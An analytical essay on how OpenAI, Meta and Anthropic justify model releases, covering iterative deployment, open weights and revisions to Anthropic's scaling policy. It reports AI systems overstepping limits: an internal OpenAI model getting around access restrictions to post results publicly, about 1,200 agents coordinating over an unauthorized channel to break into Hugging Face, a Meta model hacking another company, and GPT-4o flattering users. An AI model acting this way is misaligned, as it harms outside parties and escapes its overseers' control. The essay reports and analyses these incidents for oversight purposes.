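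Sam Altman repeated the point in 2026. In a February speech in Delhi, he said that society needs to use each new level of AI capability and have time to integrate it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* treated the essay partly as a defense of OpenAI's business decisions.

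### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, who co-authored the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 account. He said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with "lessons shared at each step," and that no part of it depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, since the dangers they list are ordinary, like spam and fake news. But there is some support for OpenAI. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if the field succeeded in building AGI, it would need many "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So rehearsing for AGI was part of the motive, though people who expect AGI to arrive gradually might also want to rehearse.

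The history matters because it affects who has the burden of proof. In 2019, OpenAI held back each larger model until it had some evidence about the smaller ones. Brundage feared that under the 2025 version, the company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it held anything back. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the earlier caution was a mistake, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, or the delay may have helped. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2019 that it could not be aware of every threat. In his 2026 essay, Altman also includes the older rule, promising to err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax constraints as evidence comes in.

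### Why small steps might be safer

OpenAI's argument relies on large jumps in AI capability being disproportionately harmful. Suppose that AI improves by ten units over some period, and that the harm from each release grows with the square of the jump. One release containing all ten units would do 100 units of harm, while ten releases of one unit each would do 10 in total. If harm grew only in proportion to the jump, the two plans would be equally harmful. It is plausible that large jumps are disproportionately harmful, since a school or a security team that can cope with one change at a time may be overwhelmed by ten at once.

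The argument also relies on the releases not speeding up AI development. If the revenue and rivalry they create make each of the ten steps four units instead of one, the total harm is 160, which is worse than the single jump. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment in its 2023 essay on AGI. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

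If the argument is sound, outsiders should be able to observe the following:

- Public use reveals faults that testing missed.
- Institutions adapt between one release and the next.
- No large gap opens between what companies hold and what the public has seen.

### What public use reveals

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

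The company published a detailed post-mortem a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, automated tests had looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, though, had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it. OpenAI went with the user data over the testers' impressions, which it described in the post-mortem as "the wrong call."

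By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI can reasonably count this as support for its argument. Within days, public use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and the company corrected it. OpenAI also learned how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been hard to discover in a laboratory. It said such use had been less common even a year earlier.

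The software developer Simon Willison (2025) instead thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers. On this reading, the public release confirmed, with some harm to users, what a few employees already suspected. User data also helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test, itself a small public trial, then gave a misleading result because people liked being agreed with.

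Public use therefore did reveal something, but revealing it may not have required 500 million people. OpenAI itself proposed an additional "alpha" phase for volunteers before some future launches. It also promised to block launches over problems like deception and personality even when A/B tests looked good. Keeping that promise could mean withholding a version that users prefer, so it would be better evidence of sincerity than the apology.

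One case supports the prediction more than it supports the policy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its tests had missed. Once, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them to a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

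OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," but this deployment was inside the company. OpenAI learned things from real use that it had not learned from tests, and did so before selling the model to anyone. This is much stronger evidence for gradual use, starting with a small and closely watched group, than for releasing models to the public quickly.

### Whether institutions keep up

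GPT-2 prompted university researchers to study its persuasiveness and potential for propaganda. It also led OpenAI to contribute what it had learned to a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also used a staged release for its own language model, Grover. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Much of this work took place while OpenAI was still withholding the largest model, so outside experts can start to adapt to a model before the public gets access to it.

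The US government's conduct in 2026 is better evidence of adaptation, because it affected what companies could sell. Anthropic briefly had to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls barring foreign access to them. The restrictions ended in late June, after weeks of talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards. Officials also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public release in July. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that Altman did not detail those changes. He called such testing good if it was "understandable, fair and quick," and guessed that the next round would be much smoother.

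This fits the prediction fairly well, since officials seem to have been developing a procedure from one model to the next. But the procedure was to inspect models before release, which a government could do for a model the public had never used. The episode therefore doesn't show that public release was necessary for the government to adapt. Showing that would require tracing a particular law or institutional reform to public experience with a particular model, and separating the effect of that experience from the effects of lobbying, elections and private briefings.

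The time between releases matters too. Altman wrote in 2026 that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time." The stages of GPT-2 came about three months apart, and each was only a larger version of the same model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Two months may be enough for an agency to repeat a test, but few legislatures could pass a law in that time, and few school systems could redesign their exams. A company that wanted institutions to adapt between releases would need to base its schedule partly on how fast they were adapting, not only on when its next model was ready.

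### The gap between companies and the public

OpenAI's own posts show that in 2026 it had models the public had not seen. In May it announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This was the long-running model described above, and two months later OpenAI still allowed only limited internal access to it. During May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Anthropic has also withheld a model from general release, and staff at both companies have expressed fears about unreleased systems.

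How large the gap was is harder to say. OpenAI described one of the research models as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of its public model, and expected models from other developers to reach comparable capabilities soon. That suggests a lead of months. But models of similar size can differ greatly in ability, and a few months' lead matters more when progress is fast. Roughly,

capability gap = rate of progress × delay before release

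OpenAI's models have improved roughly seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, by the measure that Cotra and Denain studied. A six-month delay like GPT-4's would now open a gap about seven times as wide between the models OpenAI has and those the public can use. To keep the gap as narrow as it was then, OpenAI would have to release a model less than four weeks after training it. The conflict between careful testing and a narrow gap doesn't depend on the exact figures, because each month of testing widens the gap more when AI improves faster.

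A developer can ease this conflict by telling people what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI did so when it announced the mathematical result and when it described the long-running model's failures. Such disclosures inform governments and rivals without giving anyone access. They don't replace firsthand experience, which OpenAI argued in 2023 had brought people into the debate more effectively. But a company that releases models to prevent surprise should also be willing to report promptly on the ones it withholds.

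### A failure that came before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved had not yet been released. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized channel to help one another and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and response from the investigation.

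In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that it "should never have occurred." Iterative deployment does little to protect against a failure like this, because small releases limit a model's effects only if the model affects the outside world mainly after its developer releases it. In this incident, a model that OpenAI never planned to sell harmed an outside company. OpenAI also acknowledged that the evaluation lacked some of the safeguards it uses for its public products.

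Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. The flattery episode was much less serious, but some staff had also noticed something wrong beforehand. In both cases OpenAI already had some of the information it needed, and releasing more models to gather more would not have fixed its failure to use what it had.

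### The case for releasing anyway

Releasing models step by step looks better when the alternative is secret development. A company that stops releasing models may keep training them and using them internally, and everyone else then has to rely on its description of what they can do. Altman argues that a few companies controlling superintelligence would be much worse than many people having access to it. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that withholding a model makes it safe, since OpenAI had not released the model that drove the attack.

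Releasing models in small steps also lets a company recover from many mistakes. OpenAI undid the flattering update within days and could then revise its launch process to account for what had gone wrong. If it had kept its chatbots private for several years and then released a far more capable one, millions of people might have begun asking it for personal advice before anyone knew how it behaved in that role. Holding a model back may also gain little time if other developers are close behind. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in 2019, others had already released larger language models.

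This is a good argument for gradual release, but it doesn't settle how fast to go or who should get access. In 2025, OpenAI listed several options short of full release for riskier models, including limiting them to trusted users and releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. Altman's example of an extreme danger is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. If someone used such a model to create and release a pathogen, withdrawing the model afterward wouldn't undo the release.

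### What OpenAI revised

A policy of learning from experience is hard to refute, because a smooth release suggests it works and a bad one provides lessons. OpenAI took the lack of harm from GPT-2 as a sign that it had worried too much, and took the failures of its long-running model as support for iterative deployment.

Someone who sincerely believed the argument would lose confidence in it if releases caused irreversible harm, if institutions kept falling further behind, or if releases mainly intensified the race. Serious failures before release should also lead them to revise the policy, because such failures show that controlling the size of each public step is not enough. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it didn't say how anyone would recognize the shift.

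OpenAI changed its position on internal development after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which was estimated to use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

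Part of this followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that had already committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI judged that Astra, which it said had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety, and the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically."

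Following a burdensome rule written before the occasion arose is better evidence of sincerity than announcing a new one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, and even a company that cared only about its property would have paused some work and tightened security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the former board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, but the article cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

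OpenAI's approach to public release changed less. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of the pause. Early that month, Altman said of AI's growing risks that "we have risen to this challenge all along the way," as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported. The company had already written that the July incident should never have occurred. Altman had said in April that OpenAI might someday have to trade some of the benefits of wide access for more resilience. The clearest sign that it meant this would be a decision to hold back a model, even though it had passed OpenAI's own safety tests, because institutions had not yet adapted to the previous one.

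## Meta's argument that open models are safer

The models OpenAI sells usually stay on servers it controls, so it can change them or switch them off after release. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known for publishing the weights of its models, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run them. People who download the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer later wants to withdraw it. Meta therefore can't undo a release the way OpenAI undid the update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

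In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that publishing model weights was safer than withholding them. The letter accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model.

### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg treated accidents and misuse separately. He argued that open models should have fewer accidents because many outsiders can examine and test them, and that open-source software has historically been more secure for that reason.

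On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can hold criminals in check because they have far more computing power. He added that keeping weights secret would do little against hostile states, which could steal them. He also made the political argument that open models would prevent a handful of companies from concentrating power over AI.

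The same letter had a section on why openness was good for Meta. Apple's control of its phones had constrained Meta's products for years, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as well. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools for it. He also expected competition to stay so close that Meta would lose little of its advantage by giving away any one model. Meta could afford to give its models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model."

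Publishing Llama was weak evidence that Meta's safety argument was sincere, since by Zuckerberg's own account it cost Meta little and brought commercial benefits. None of this shows whether open models are safe.

### Whether defenders keep pace

The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still run experiments on open weights that they couldn't run through a chat window, and much academic safety research depends on this. But if outsiders find a fault, the corrected model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

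Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a government has 100 times as much computing power as a criminal gang, and both run the same model to look for flaws in hospital software. The government will probably find a given flaw first. But if hospitals take 60 days to install the fix, the gang has up to 60 days to find and use the flaw, and the government's extra computing power doesn't shorten that period. Biology could be worse for defenders, because testing and manufacturing a vaccine may take much longer than designing a pathogen.

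Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that almost no system would be safe if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, but that if everyone had it, people would use it to harden their systems. He cited the response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which defenders used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities. For biology, he relied less on defenders having the same model and proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, both of which depend on governments acting in time.

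### Caution, then a partial return

On July 30, 2025, a year after the Llama letter, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight." He said it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He did not name the concerns or say how much risk would lead Meta to keep a model closed.

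In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from openness. Meta replied that its position had not changed, since it had never released everything it built. Zuckerberg's earlier comments support this. In April 2024, three months before the Llama letter, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. But on the day of the 2025 letter, he also gave investors a commercial reason for withholding some models. He said some were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

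Meta's releases in 2026 came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division it set up during its 2025 overhaul.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer | Weights published |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No decision on weights |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Through Meta's own services |
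| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Weights published, with limited commercial terms |

In August, Zuckerberg promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta had released two newer models by the time Muse Spark Open appeared. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a system with 816 billion parameters, built for coding and long tasks, so the release was substantial. Three days earlier, *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) had introduced the company's most capable models, which developers access through the hosted Meta Model API. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the position fairly well, since Meta is again publishing strong models but not its strongest.

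Meta's safety argument has shifted along with its releases. Zuckerberg now calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, and considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But his main remedy is to give billions of people personal agents, which Meta can supply without publishing any weights. Users would depend on Meta to keep providing these agents, whereas they could keep using a downloaded model whatever Meta decided. Meta also promises a private mode that even it can't see into, which limits its power over users but doesn't remove that dependence. The 2024 argument about concentrated power supported open weights specifically, but the 2026 version can also justify a closed subscription service, as long as enough people can afford it.

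### What had changed by July 2025

AI had become more capable by the 2025 letter, in which Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves. But the 2024 letter had already anticipated stronger models, including ones that might help individuals create entirely new harms. He argued then that such models would make wide deployment more important, because large actors would need equally good AI to hold bad actors in check. Under the 2024 argument, greater capability is therefore a reason for caution only if one of the argument's premises has failed.

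Evidence of risk had grown as well. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July each released a model with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Both did so as a precaution, because they were no longer confident that such models would give a would-be attacker little help. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had proposed judging a model by whether it enabled more harm than a quick internet search. If models were beginning to fail that comparison, he had a good reason to reconsider, but he did not mention it.

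Bellan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* that Meta felt it was falling behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also published a model close to the American frontier. On the original reasoning, both changes in competition reduced the apparent downsides of openness, because a company that is behind has fewer secrets to give away, and publishing a model adds less danger when a similar one is already free to download.

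Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new AI effort. It told investors to expect $66 billion to $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, compared with about $39 billion the year before. Spending is not part of the 2024 safety argument, but it matters a great deal to the business argument, because a company that has invested that much has more reason to charge for the result.

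### The cost test in both directions

The innocent explanation is that stronger models change the balance of risk. Publishing models may be sensible until they can help someone make a pathogen, and reckless after that, so a person can consistently favor openness in 2024 and caution a year later. The remark to Patel shows that Zuckerberg had this possibility in mind before Meta's finances gave him a reason to. Meta also set risk thresholds for developing and releasing models in its *Frontier AI Framework*, first issued in early 2025, some months before the letter about being careful.

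The suspicious explanation is that openness no longer served Meta's commercial interests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* shows that by July 2026 the company was selling developers access to its models, so Zuckerberg's main reason why Meta could afford openness no longer held. He had also changed his mind about the value of a lead. In 2024 he inferred from close competition that giving a model away surrendered little, but in 2026 he inferred from the same closeness that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." He was writing partly about America's lead over China, but the reasoning applies equally to a company deciding when to publish its weights.

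So the cost test counts against Meta for the period up to April 2026, but less strongly than it seems to, because risk and cost rose together.

Meta's return to open models is more informative. Evidence of danger was still growing in the summer of 2026. Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If Meta had closed its earlier models only for safety reasons, it would presumably have kept the next ones closed too, or explained why releasing them had become acceptable. Zuckerberg's explanation for resuming was "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," which doesn't address whether the risk had changed.

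Openness had meanwhile become useful to Meta again. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted the US to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated Meta's announcement as an attempt to revive a struggling strategy and to set the company apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

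Yet Meta lost revenue by releasing Muse Spark Open, because several cloud companies now sell access to it in competition with Meta's own service. The license may let Meta recover some of that revenue. Lighter regulation is an unlikely motive for publishing Meta's largest models. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

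Zuckerberg's preference for openness may well be sincere while Meta decides which models to open, and when, largely for commercial reasons. That would be dishonest only if Meta attributed those commercial decisions to safety.

### Motives stated openly

Outsiders can reach even this conclusion only because Zuckerberg explained frankly in 2024 why openness suited Meta. Anyone who took his sentence about selling access seriously could have predicted that Meta would become less open if it started doing so. If Meta had stayed just as open while selling access, that would have been good evidence that safety reasons influenced its decisions independently of its business interests.

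Safety is the only reason the 2025 letter gives for holding models back, so a reader has to either take any closed model as a sign of danger or guess at motives Zuckerberg left out. In the 2026 essay he is more open about competition but doesn't discuss advertising, Meta's main business, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. An agent that knows its user's health, finances and relationships could be very valuable to an advertising company, so Meta has a reason to want personal agents everywhere whether or not they balance anyone's power.

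### Naming the threshold in advance

A company can make its position much easier to test by writing down in advance what evidence would change it. For example, Meta could have written in 2024 that it would publish every model unless tests showed that people without biology training completed a set percentage more of the steps toward a weapon with the model than with a search engine. A later decision to close a model would then come with a test result, and if that result was below the threshold, outsiders would know to look for another reason.

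Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier framework in April 2026, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control over AI. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open received additional safety training and met the thresholds for release. In its announcement, Meta also invites developers to retrain the model. Retraining can remove safeguards, so the most relevant results are from testers who deliberately tried to remove them.

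Meta writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise both. Anthropic's revised policy has the same problem. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that independent directors would get the power to approve the release criteria and review whether models meet them. This would help if the directors used that power, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wrote in the 2026 essay that Meta should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge." He said in advance what would change his mind, but this condition comes too late, because the weights would already be on thousands of computers by the time anyone saw such an example. Nobody can reverse the release, so the condition has to be something testers can observe beforehand.

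Meta could help show whether it kept Muse Wonder closed for safety or commercial reasons by testing the model against the standard that Muse Spark Open had to meet and publishing the result. If Muse Wonder failed, safety would be enough to explain the decision. If it passed and Meta still withheld the weights, the reason would more likely be commercial. The timing of later releases will also provide evidence. If Meta opens each model soon after its successor goes on sale, whatever the tests find, that would suggest it is following its product cycle, although a regular delay could also give defenders a head start with the better model. If Meta waits longer when tests find more danger, even as rivals gain customers, the delays would be much harder to explain commercially.

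## Anthropic's promises of restraint and how they changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which stated in advance what would make the company hold back, something Meta's 2024 letter did not do. The policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards they needed were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Several people also say that Anthropic had earlier assured them it would not push the frontier of AI forward. Anthropic never put this in a published policy, and by 2026 it was clearly pushing the frontier.

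### Why a safety-minded company builds frontier models

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021. Their argument for founding it is roughly as follows.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. Much of the research needed to make it safe requires access to the most capable models, which universities and charities can't afford to train.
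3. A company at the frontier can influence rivals, who may copy its safeguards, and governments, which listen to the people building the technology.
4. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money, so the company has to sell its models.
5. The benefits of this research and influence outweigh the harm of adding another competitor to the race.

The first four steps would suit a company that cared only about revenue, because they support building and selling the best models it can. Restraint matters for the fifth. Anthropic would add less to the race if it never released anything more capable than its rivals' models, and its own models would add less danger if it stopped whenever its safeguards fell behind. Keeping such promises could cost the company a lot of revenue, so doing so would have been good evidence that it believed the founding argument on its merits.

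Anthropic's founding argument can also justify abandoning its promises of restraint, because if the company falls behind, it loses the research access and influence it was founded to gain.

### The promise that nobody wrote down

On March 4, 2024, Anthropic announced Claude 3 and reported that the largest version, Opus, beat its competitors on most of the common tests of AI ability. Some people who followed the company were surprised, because they had thought it would avoid releasing a model that outperformed its competitors' models.

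Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to go first. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees told him something similar in 2022 as a reason to worry less about the company.

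Anthropic staff replied that the company had never made such a commitment. No published document contains one, and the three accounts of it differ. Moskovitz's version might have allowed the release of Claude 3, because GPT-4 was almost a year old and Opus beat it only narrowly on many tests. Releasing the best model available was a clear departure from Gwern's version.

Moskovitz and Gwern each described their own conversation with Amodei, so their accounts are better evidence than a rumor passed from one to the other. But both were recalling private conversations after the launch had made the subject controversial. Anthropic's earlier releases don't settle much either. Its first two Claude models were weaker than GPT-4, as the supposed promise required, but a young company that couldn't build anything better would have released the same models.

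Whatever Amodei said in 2022 no longer describes Anthropic. The company wrote in the introduction to its October 2024 policy about addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability." On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's combined capability index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the release added roughly four months of progress at the usual rate. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

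Nobody can prove that a company broke an unwritten promise, because nobody can check its terms, conditions or intended duration. Amodei may have been describing a current plan that his listeners took for a permanent one. But outsiders can ask what the company did about any misunderstanding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have known people were making career decisions based on this impression, and he saw no sign that it had tried to correct them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that talk of not pushing the frontier had helped recruit people worried about AI safety, and thought it had mattered considerably more than the RSP did.

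Anthropic would have lost some goodwill and perhaps some recruits by correcting the impression, and it lost nothing by staying silent. This is evidence that the company was not fully candid by 2024, but not that Amodei was lying in 2022.

### The pause commitment

Outsiders have much more evidence about the RSP, because Anthropic published every version. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic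 promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next safety level. It expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant in a year or two. That was a good forecast, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later.

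Anthropic also rejected the argument from marginal risk. It wrote in a footnote that a model's level could fall if society's defenses improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. The existence of a rival model that poses a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," Anthropic wrote, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, describes the RSP as a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting" and calls the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

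*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, shows how Anthropic widened the escape clause in its policy. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case to the US government for regulation.

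The main text of version 2.0 showed little sign of this retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also said Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic changed the policy eight times between its first version and July 2026.

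| Version | Date | Main change affecting restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduces the pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Widens the exception to cover rivals with weaker safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
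| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the general pause commitment and adds public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gives an outside trust power over external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research and the circulation of full Risk Reports |

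Anthropic took its written rules seriously in some respects. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its change log that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A company that saw the policy purely as publicity would have had little reason to mention this.

The version 2.2 change reflects less well on Anthropic, because the company narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. That may be right, but Anthropic made the argument when it needed a reason to narrow the standard.

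### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It had earlier expected more capable models to need security strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign government, but version 3.0 made that security a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

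Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals the company would grade itself on. It also added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months and cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, must approve the report. The company must also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

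Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

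These conditions reverse the burden of proof. Under version 2.0, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas under version 3.0, doubt about competitors releases Anthropic from its promise to delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether the conditions apply. Even a company with a lead may find it hard to show that the lead will last. For example, when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November 2026, OpenAI matched it in about a week.

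None of the later versions restored the pause commitment. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence doesn't show that Anthropic intends to pause, because a company with no intention of pausing could publish it just as easily.

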